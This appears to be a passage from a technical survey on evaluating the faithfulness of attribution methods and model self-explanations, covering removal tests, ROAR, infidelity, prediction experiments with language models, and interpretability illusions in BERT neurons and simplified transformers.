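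To score an attribution this way, DeYoung and colleagues turned it into a rationale by keeping the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn, then averaged the results. They tested attention weights, gradients, LIME and random scores on seven datasets. LIME did best on both measures in six of the seven, so the two often agree. But gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets and worse on sufficiency in five, by 0.009 to 0.015. On three datasets, random scores did slightly better than gradients on sufficiency.

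### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the order of an attribution's scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also uses their values. If I is a change to the input x, drawn from some distribution μ, the infidelity of an attribution Φ is

INFD(Φ) = E[(IᵀΦ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²], with I drawn from μ.

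IᵀΦ is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower values are better.

In the film review, each of the two phrases is coded as 1 if present and 0 if deleted. An attribution that gives 0.10 to "wonderful film" and 0.60 to "but they were right" has an infidelity of zero if the researcher only deletes one phrase at a time, because these values equal the drops in the table. If deleting both phrases leaves a score of 0.25, the real drop is 0.65. The attribution predicts a drop of 0.70, so the squared error is 0.0025.

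The result therefore depends on μ, and Yeh and colleagues prove which attribution is best for several choices of it. If the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient. If each change deletes one whole feature, the best is occlusion, which scores a feature by the drop that its deletion causes. For a particular distribution over random subsets of features, the best is the Shapley value. Someone who compares these methods by infidelity can therefore favour one of them by the choice of μ, before running any experiment. Yeh and colleagues argue that some choices are better than others. For photographs, they suggest deleting whole squares instead of scattered pixels, because deleting scattered pixels removes little information when the neighbouring pixels reveal what was there.

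### Inputs the model never saw

Removing parts of an input can leave something unlike the model's training data, such as a review cut down to "but they were right" or a photograph full of grey holes. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters for an image classifier that was right on 76.68% of ordinary test images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the original network must have failed largely because it had never seen such images. A drop in the output after a removal may mean that the explanation found something important, or only that the altered input was unlike the model's training data.

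Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on chance factors, such as its random weights before training. These factors affect both the explanations and the scores researchers give them. Readers who are told that a word was important don't expect that claim to depend on chance.

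Developers can also exploit the problem. Some versions of SHAP combine feature values that would never occur together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes models that illegally discriminate on ordinary inputs but behave differently on SHAP's artificial ones, so the explanations make the models look fair. A removal test using the same artificial inputs would probably confirm those explanations.

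An obvious remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic. According to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, some researchers use a generative network to fill in the deleted features, and others train separate classifiers for different subsets of features. But if the surroundings of a deleted patch reveal its contents, a good generator will restore them, and deleting the patch will appear to make no difference.

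The problem takes a different form inside a network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that asking whether an ablated network is in a familiar state often makes little sense, because the input almost completely determines which values its components take together. Changing one component alone nearly always produces a combination of values that no input would. The paper instead distinguishes between deleting a component's information and "spoofing", where the replacement value gives the rest of the network misleading information.

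### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues responded to their finding with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute an attribution for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. They repeat this for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. The better the attribution, the faster the new networks' accuracy should fall as more pixels are replaced. Because these networks are trained on altered images, their accuracy no longer falls simply because such images are unfamiliar.

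An artificial example shows the advantage of retraining. Hooker and colleagues made data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as they removed the useless features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

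Plain gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients did no better on photographs than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared attributions and VarGrad takes their variance.

However, ROAR tests different networks from the one that the attribution explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after pixels are removed, those pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

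ROAR can score a false attribution above a faithful one. In the A-and-B example, the features always occur together and the model uses only B. A faithful attribution ranks B at the top and A at the bottom with the irrelevant features. When the researcher removes B, the retrained networks learn to use A, so their accuracy stays high until almost no features are left. A false attribution that ranks both A and B highly scores better because accuracy collapses as soon as both are gone. Hooker and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign of redundant features. Such a drop would show that A and B are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

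Another problem is that filling every gap with the same colour leaves the shape of the removed area visible. If an attribution always marks the body of a bird, a new network can learn to recognise the bird-shaped blank. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes two later variants, ROAD and Eval-X, that were prompted by criticism of the fixed filling.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more serious fault in ROAR. They processed finished attribution maps without using the model or the data. This can't add any information about the model, yet it often improved the maps' ROAR scores. They traced the improvement to a bias towards blurry maps, which they also found in ROAD. The bias may explain some of the success of methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of an input. It can't explain all of it, because the original SmoothGrad also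 averages such maps and did worse than a single map in Hooker and colleagues' tests.

### Controlling how much information remains

A softer approach is to keep each word at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score, instead of removing the top words outright. The model sees a word with a score of 0.8, for example, in about 80% of the trials. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that this test rewards methods for giving every word a high score, because the model then sees more of the text.

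They demonstrated this on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average, and the established attribution methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores came second out of eight methods on the soft version of sufficiency. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, ranked higher, and it kept 62 words.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For example, two words with scores of 0.81 and 0.25 have an average of 0.53. Setting α = 0.5 changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. The ranking of the words stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results. With this correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on the same film reviews, with both Llama and a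 second model, Mistral-7B.

The correction worked less well for comprehensiveness. On a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, random scores ranked first among nine methods with one language model and second with the other. Huang and Chan report that the real methods generally beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5. They are unsure whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but this is modest evidence in its favour because random scores did so well.

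### Models trained to accept removals

Hase and colleagues proposed changing the model's training so that it handles removals sensibly. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, partly around this idea. It is trained to reconstruct text in which a special mask has replaced some of the words, so masked words are familiar inputs, and the model has learned to treat the mask as a lack of information at that position.

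Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness through two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the attribution to predict the effect of an intervention. If Δ is the actual change in the output score and Δ̂ is the change that the attribution implies, then |Δ − Δ̂| must be no more than a stated tolerance. Validity requires that training prepared the model for the intervention. A removal test on an ordinary classifier can fail the validity condition even if the attribution's predictions are accurate, because the classifier never learned to handle inputs with missing parts.

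Under this definition, the evaluator must also choose a family of interventions, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Madsen and colleagues score a word by how much the output changes when the mask replaces it. These scores are correct by definition for masking one word at a time, but they may be wrong for masking two. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", masking either one alone may change nothing, while masking both changes the label. Training with masks doesn't remove this redundancy, and it doesn't settle whether a good rationale is one that the model needs or one that is enough by itself.

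The approach is useful mainly to people who can choose how their model is trained. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Their work comes from Guide Labs, which makes the model.

### Predicting the size of an effect but not its direction

Agreement can also be partial. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP identifies the sparse autoencoder features that affect a language model's output. They used GPT-2 Small, an autoencoder with 32,768 features and sentences from film reviews. They trained probes to use these features to predict whether a sentence was positive, then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction.

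They then intervened on the language model itself. For each of 116 features, they increased its activation at the last word of a sentence and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between the attribution scores and these effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Probe | Attribution | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
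|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP was somewhat informative about which features had large effects, but not about whether a feature pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". The linear probe's weights were somewhat informative about the direction of a feature's effect, but not its size. Only the correlations above 0.2 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

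Averaging probably explains much of SHAP's failure on direction for the linear probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP score over 2,000 sentences. With a linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in those sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets came from the same collection, so the difference is mostly chance and can have either sign. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.30 in the 2,000 sentences and 0.35 in the background gets a score of 2 × (0.30 − 0.35) = −0.10, even though increasing its activation always raises the probe's score.

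In a further experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero and compared the effects with SHAP scores for individual sentences. With the linear probe, the correlation for direction among features active in the sentence was 0.144 for the individual scores and −0.311 for the averaged ones. For size, the averaged scores did at least as well. These results fit the explanation that averaging loses information about direction, but SHAP was only a weak guide even without averaging.

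They also edited sentences so they would know the source of any change in sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly.

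SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural probe) much better than with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated it with random samples of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction. SHAP explained the probe while the interventions tested GPT-2, so some of the mismatch may arise because the probe and the language model use features differently.

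### Three parts of a faithfulness metric

Some faithfulness metrics would not penalise an attribution for getting the direction wrong. Comprehensiveness counts a rise in the score after a removal against the explanation. Another metric, called prediction gap on important features, counts any change in its favour. Shanklin and colleagues developed a common notation for such differences. They write a faithfulness metric as

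Faith(e) = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν.

Here ν determines which altered inputs the evaluator compares with the original, ℓ measures how strongly the model's response to each one supports the explanation e, and 𝒜 combines the results into one number. For comprehensiveness, ℓ is the drop in the model's score when the rationale is removed, and no averaging is needed because this is the only comparison. For infidelity, ν is the distribution of changes to the input and ℓ is the negative squared error. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form, and each rewritten metric ranks explanations in the same order as the original. ROAR doesn't fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

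They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation of the same output as best. In their example, a model scores 20 when all four features are present, and removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each attribution's rationale is its two highest-scoring features.

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
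|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution that matches the individual drops exactly is the worst of the three on both other measures. Removing feature 1 or feature 2 alone causes the largest drops, but keeping only those two features gives a score of just 1 out of 20. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially strange. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, not that they are common. The result for LIME in DeYoung and colleagues' experiments suggests that one method can often do best on two measures. The result for gradients and attention shows that reversals also happen with real models.

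Shanklin and colleagues call faithfulness incompletely specified because a rationale doesn't come with a definite claim. Marking "But they were right" as the rationale could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to support it. They think the explanation's purpose should decide which meaning applies. The same is true of attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method relies on assumptions, such as what to compare the input with. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

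### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Congress wanted the notices to make it harder for lenders to discriminate, and to help applicants learn where they fell short and correct errors.

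Shanklin and colleagues examine a proposal from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The proposed procedure compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, and uses a Shapley method to divide the difference in their risk scores among the factors. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a certain faithfulness metric, so the bank's procedure contains an implicit definition of faithfulness.

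That definition includes a reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure, though the method allows other profiles. Shanklin and colleagues argue for an applicant who only just qualifies. The notice should explain why the bank refused someone instead of approving her, and one of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. A comparison with an excellent applicant might list weaknesses that many successful applicants share.

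How to treat factors that act together is harder to settle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

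Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also rank the explanations differently here if they are applied to the risk score. Correcting late payments and credit use removes 7 of the 9.5 points, while correcting late payments and inquiries removes 5.5, so the first pair scores better on comprehensiveness. But late payments and inquiries, the bank's choice, score better on sufficiency because they account for 5.5 points alone, while late payments and credit use account for only 3.

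Comprehensiveness seems more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix, but Shanklin and colleagues are more cautious and give a counterexample. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing. A rule based on individual corrections would then attribute the penalty to neither factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes support a reference close to the approval threshold, but don't determine how to treat joint effects.

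### An open definition or bad measurement

A competing view is that the metrics disagree because some of them measure faithfulness badly. Several of the failures above support this view. Random scores came second on soft sufficiency because they kept more words, and ROAR scores improved after processing that added no information about the model. No reasonable interpretation of a rationale would justify either result. The fall to 0.5% accuracy on damaged images is also a measurement problem if the aim was to find which pixels carried information.

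But better measurement would not remove every disagreement. The film review and the four-feature example involve no sampling error, and the rankings would stay the same even if the model had trained on every altered input. Shanklin and colleagues are right that resolving these cases requires deciding what the explanation is supposed to mean.

Their argument against the measurement view is weaker. They point out that each of the eight reconstructions reproduces the original metric exactly, and infer that the metrics differ in what they define, not in how well they measure it. But any formula defines some quantity exactly, even the soft sufficiency score that favoured random attributions, so an exact reconstruction can't show that the quantity is worth measuring. They allow that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, could count as either specification or measurement.

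An evaluator can treat the two problems separately. Random attributions, blurred maps and edge detectors are controls that are easy to run, and a metric that ranks them highly is unsuitable for any purpose. The choice among the remaining metrics depends on the claim being tested. For example, removing a patient's age tests whether a classifier needed it to reach a diagnosis, while keeping only the age tests whether it was enough.

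All eight metrics use only the model's outputs, so they can't distinguish the two circuits for the shapes-and-faces puzzle. Definitions based on consistency across instances can't distinguish them either.

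## Prediction experiments: forecasting a model's behaviour on new inputs

People rarely want an explanation only for the case in front of them. A doctor who reads why a model diagnosed heart disease in one patient also wants to know what it will do with the next. Prediction experiments measure simulatability, or how much an explanation helps an observer with this. The observer, who may be a person or another model, makes predictions without the explanation and then with it, and the improvement is the score:

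simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 percentage points.

The subtraction matters because an observer may predict well without learning anything about the model. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending without any tool for inspecting them. An evaluator model then used the explanations to predict whether a change to the input would raise or lower the classifier's score. It was right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and none of the methods that examined the classifiers did better. The language model could rely on general knowledge of what is associated with diabetes or crime. When Kim and colleagues removed the number of previous crimes from the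 reoffending data and retrained the classifier, the evaluator's accuracy on that dataset fell from 78% to 54%.

### How an explanation can give away the answer

An explanation can also score well by revealing the answer. Suppose the observer has to predict the model's diagnosis of the same patient that the explanation is about. The explanation "The chest pain points to heart disease" tells the observer the diagnosis, even if the model ignored the chest pain and relied on the patient's age.

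Asking an observer to predict the model's answer to a changed input removes this advantage. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, the observer sees the original case and the model's answer both with and without the explanation, so an explanation that only repeats the answer doesn't help. The observer then predicts the model's answer for a similar case, such as a younger patient with the same chest pain. The explanation above suggests that the answer will stay the same, which is wrong if the model relied on age.

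The paper chooses changed inputs with a mix of true labels, because otherwise an observer who always repeated the original answer would nearly always be right. The changed inputs also can't be too different from the original. In an example the paper takes from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which was irrelevant to the original question and so isn't in the explanation.

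### Results for 18 language models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies this design to self-explanations from 18 models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered binary questions from seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about a car that can swerve. Each of the 7,000 tests paired a question with a similar one from the same dataset, usually a record that differed in one or two features. Five language models acted as observers.

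An observer who is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, so the paper divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

In the example with 70% and 79%, the score is 9/30, or 30%. A score of 100% would mean that every prediction made with the explanations was correct, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made predictions less accurate.

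Explanations from all 18 models made predictions of their behaviour more accurate. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement (the normalised gain). The average normalised gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. The gain increased steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

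Some explanations were what the paper calls highly misleading, meaning that they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, and the smallest models had the highest rates. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

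The paper also found that, in the income questions, such failures were more likely after changes to education or occupation, but not after changes to sex, race or age. It concluded that the models were mostly poor at describing how they used the relevant factors, rather than concealing a social bias.

Part of the shortfall was unavoidable because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most common answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%. The actual figure was 35.6%, so this randomness accounts for less than half of the gap to a perfect score.

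### The argument for prediction as a definition

The paper treats this kind of prediction as the definition of faithfulness, not only as a useful test of it. One reason it gives is that Jacovi and Goldberg's definition refers to a reasoning process that nobody can observe directly, which leaves open the details of how to measure faithfulness.

Many other tests of self-explanations plant a hint in the question and check whether the model admits to using it, or look for mistakes in the model's reasoning. Better models follow fewer hints and make fewer mistakes, so these tests have fewer cases to measure, whether or not the explanations have improved. A prediction test doesn't have this problem because any model must change its answer when a relevant input changes. The paper quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations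 for faithful reasoning.

The proposal also has a precedent in LIME, whose scores are good to the extent that its simple model predicts the network's behaviour near the input. A self-explanation could be judged the same way, by having an observer use it to predict the model's behaviour. Most users also want an explanation to help them make such predictions, since they need to know how the model will treat similar cases.

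The paper anticipates one objection, that any sensible explanation might help, whoever wrote it. To test this, it replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in every family:

| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
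| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The paper infers that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The differences are statistically reliable but small. Explanations from another model provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, although that model had no access to the decision process being explained. The models may use similar criteria, so that one model's reasons often happen to fit another's decisions, or the explanations may mostly remind observers which factors matter in heart disease. The gain would be about the same in either case, so most of it is weak evidence that a model is reporting its own reasoning.

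### Factors that predict an output without producing it

A more basic objection is that a factor can predict a model's behaviour without influencing it, as feature A does in the A-and-B example.

If a model uses feature B and an explanation says it uses A, changed inputs can expose the error only if they separate A from B. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes its changed inputs from real records, because artificial edits can produce nonsense, such as medically inconsistent cancer patients. But if A and B always occur together in the dataset, no real record will separate them. The test allows records that differ in up to two features, so a record that differs in both A and B could be included and count in favour of both explanations. Realistic inputs are therefore the right choice for measuring how well users will predict the model in practice, but a poor one for finding out which of two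 correlated features the model uses.

A false explanation of what happens inside a model can still predict the model's behaviour on every input, because a component can be a reliable sign of a behaviour without causing it. Testing on a wider range of inputs therefore wouldn't fix the definition's problem for these explanations, though it might for others.

### Two rules that agree on every training example

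*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility with 270 small transformers, which had one to three layers and learned to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well because they agreed on every training string. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "((()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order.

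Every network correctly classified at least 99% of held-out strings of the familiar kinds. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18, all with a single layer, mostly accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. These 18 can't have relied on this shortcut for the familiar strings, because it would have misclassified many of them.

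Li and colleagues aimed to forecast each network's rule from its behaviour on familiar strings alone. They looked at the attention heads, which set how much weight a network gives to each earlier position. In "())(", the third bracket is a violation because more brackets have closed than opened by that point. Some heads gave systematically different weights to violations and to other positions, as one might expect in a network that checks nesting. They classed a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

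Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject most of the new strings. Only 68% of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had such a head, so checking for one missed the rest.

Li and colleagues also compared this forecast with one that used only the number of layers and the training settings. They measured how often each forecast ranked a random network that followed the nesting rule higher than a random network that didn't, where guessing would give 0.5. The forecast based on heads scored 0.85, and the one based on settings scored 0.95. When the test networks had a combination of settings that was absent from the fitting data, the settings forecast fell to 0.54 and the heads forecast to 0.73.

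This comparison is a problem for defining faithfulness as predictive gain. Under that definition, "it has two layers" would be a better explanation in the easier test than a description of what the network does with brackets. The description predicts better in the harder test, which suggests that prediction under a larger shift is better evidence of understanding.

### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

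Li and colleagues tested whether the networks needed their hierarchical heads by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, then giving the networks the 1,000 new strings again.

The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. Networks that had them followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as expected if the heads helped to implement it. Sign-matching heads give more weight to violations only if the string ends in a violation, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions. Networks that had these heads followed the nesting rule more after the ablation. The heads had reduced rule-following, even though networks that had them were more likely to follow the rule. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

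The heads that suppressed the rule were not exactly the ones that had forecast it, so this is not a clear case of a component that predicts a behaviour it doesn't cause. For this analysis, Li and colleagues sorted the heads by what they did on the new strings, whereas the forecasts used heads sorted by what they did on familiar ones. The two groups differ because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. When heads were sorted on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting behaviour.

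A second experiment, by Li and colleagues, avoids this problem. It studied 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that has learned the grammatical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front, while one that has learned to move the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Again, the training sentences fitted both rules. The presence of an attention head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted use of the grammatical rule with a score of 0.76. The problem with this experiment is that ablating these heads changed the models' use of the rule by less than one percentage point on average.

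Here, ablating the heads used to make the forecast produced no change, so they failed the causal test. But ablation would also produce no change in a network with a backup pathway, and Li and colleagues warn that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a mechanism. In the bracket networks, ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even where it had large effects on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits work on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere.

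They describe the split between prediction and causation as an existence proof, not a general result, but the objection needs only one case. The explanation "This network follows the nesting rule because its sign-matching head tracks violations" could help an observer predict the network correctly while being wrong about what the head does. The network might still follow the nesting rule. Heads of this kind can be a sign of the algorithm a network has learned without causing its behaviour, much as red hair is associated with a difference in painkiller tolerance but doesn't cause it.

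### Neuron labels that hold in one dataset

Predictions can also fail because an explanation was true only of the data that produced it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) interpreted neurons in BERT by a common method. They collected the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for what those sentences shared. In data from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In data from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase.

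Each of these labels would probably have passed a test on held-out sentences from the same source. Neuron 221 was not unusual. The annotators examined the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and found a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% of random sets. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

As a control, Bolukbasi and colleagues also used random directions in BERT's activation space instead of neurons, and collected the sentences that lay furthest along each one. Annotators found patterns in 82% of these sets. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore no evidence that the network has a special unit for the concept they share.

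This seems to happen because BERT places similar sentences close together in its representation space, so the ones furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of that space, so the furthest sentences come from a different part of it in each dataset. Some labels may still describe something real within a dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence of both global concepts, which become more common in a certain direction from any starting point, and dataset-level concepts, which do so only in the region where one dataset lies.

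Labels may be less fragile for neurons that promote one particular next word. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that this role is more likely to stay the same across contexts. The sentences that most strongly activated the neurons it studied came from at least two sources. The paper acknowledges that a neuron might still reach its highest activation in only one kind of text, in which case the problem would return.

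Testing a neuron's label on more datasets doesn't establish what the neuron does. *Position*, the 2026 paper that calls for interpretability claims to be stated in causal terms, makes this point about automatic descriptions of features. A description may predict which held-out texts activate a feature, but, as with probes, this doesn't show that the feature affects the output. *Position* examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Many of these claims used words such as "encodes", which can suggest a causal role.

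### Simplified models that fail on new structures

Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for example by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. The simplified version makes its own predictions, so the researchers could compare them directly with the original's.

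They trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". The networks were perfect on new sequences that had the same arrangement of opening and closing brackets as a training sequence but different bracket types. They were nearly perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

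An attention head compares lists of numbers to select which earlier bracket to attend to. Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists to their positions along a few main directions, which they calculated from 1,000 training sequences. With as few as four directions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original in nearly every case where the arrangement of brackets was familiar. On new arrangements the original still did well but the simplified network often differed from it, so someone using the simplified network to forecast the original's behaviour would have predicted failures that didn't happen.

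Another simplification erred in the opposite direction and would have made the original network look more capable than it was. It made the head attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, a change that requires no training data. This version matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. The simplified versions of these networks were less faithful on other programming languages. The size of the gap varied with the type of prediction. They suggest that it is larger when a network must use one feature precisely, as when it matches brackets, and smaller when many local clues contribute to the answer.

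The original networks had learned something that worked on new arrangements, but the four main directions didn't capture all of it. Directions that hardly vary on familiar inputs may matter a lot on unfamiliar ones. As with alignment maps and new names, held-out data from the familiar distribution was too easy a test.

### Mechanisms across training runs

The forecasts for the bracket networks depended on a link between heads and rules that held across many networks. An explanation of one network is more useful if it also applies to others, but networks with the same design and training data can still differ because they start from different random weights and process the data in a different order. In the bracket experiment, changing either the starting weights or the data order alone could shift a network's accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. The 79 question-forming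 models differed in little besides these two factors, and 59 of them had the head used to forecast the grammatical rule.

It isn't obvious when two networks have the same mechanism. The position of a head within a layer is arbitrary, so position alone can't be the criterion. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes comparing components by their function, when they appear in training, where they are, how they connect to other components, and their geometry. He considers only function strictly necessary.

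Trott tested the second and third of these on heads that attend to the immediately preceding word or word fragment. He used nine training runs of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured the heads at 16 points in training. In all 36 models, the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and attended more strongly to the preceding position.

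The location of the heads was much less consistent. In the smallest models, they formed in the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others, and there was little agreement between model sizes. A claim that a head of this kind forms early in training would therefore hold in another run, but a claim that it is in layer 3 might not.

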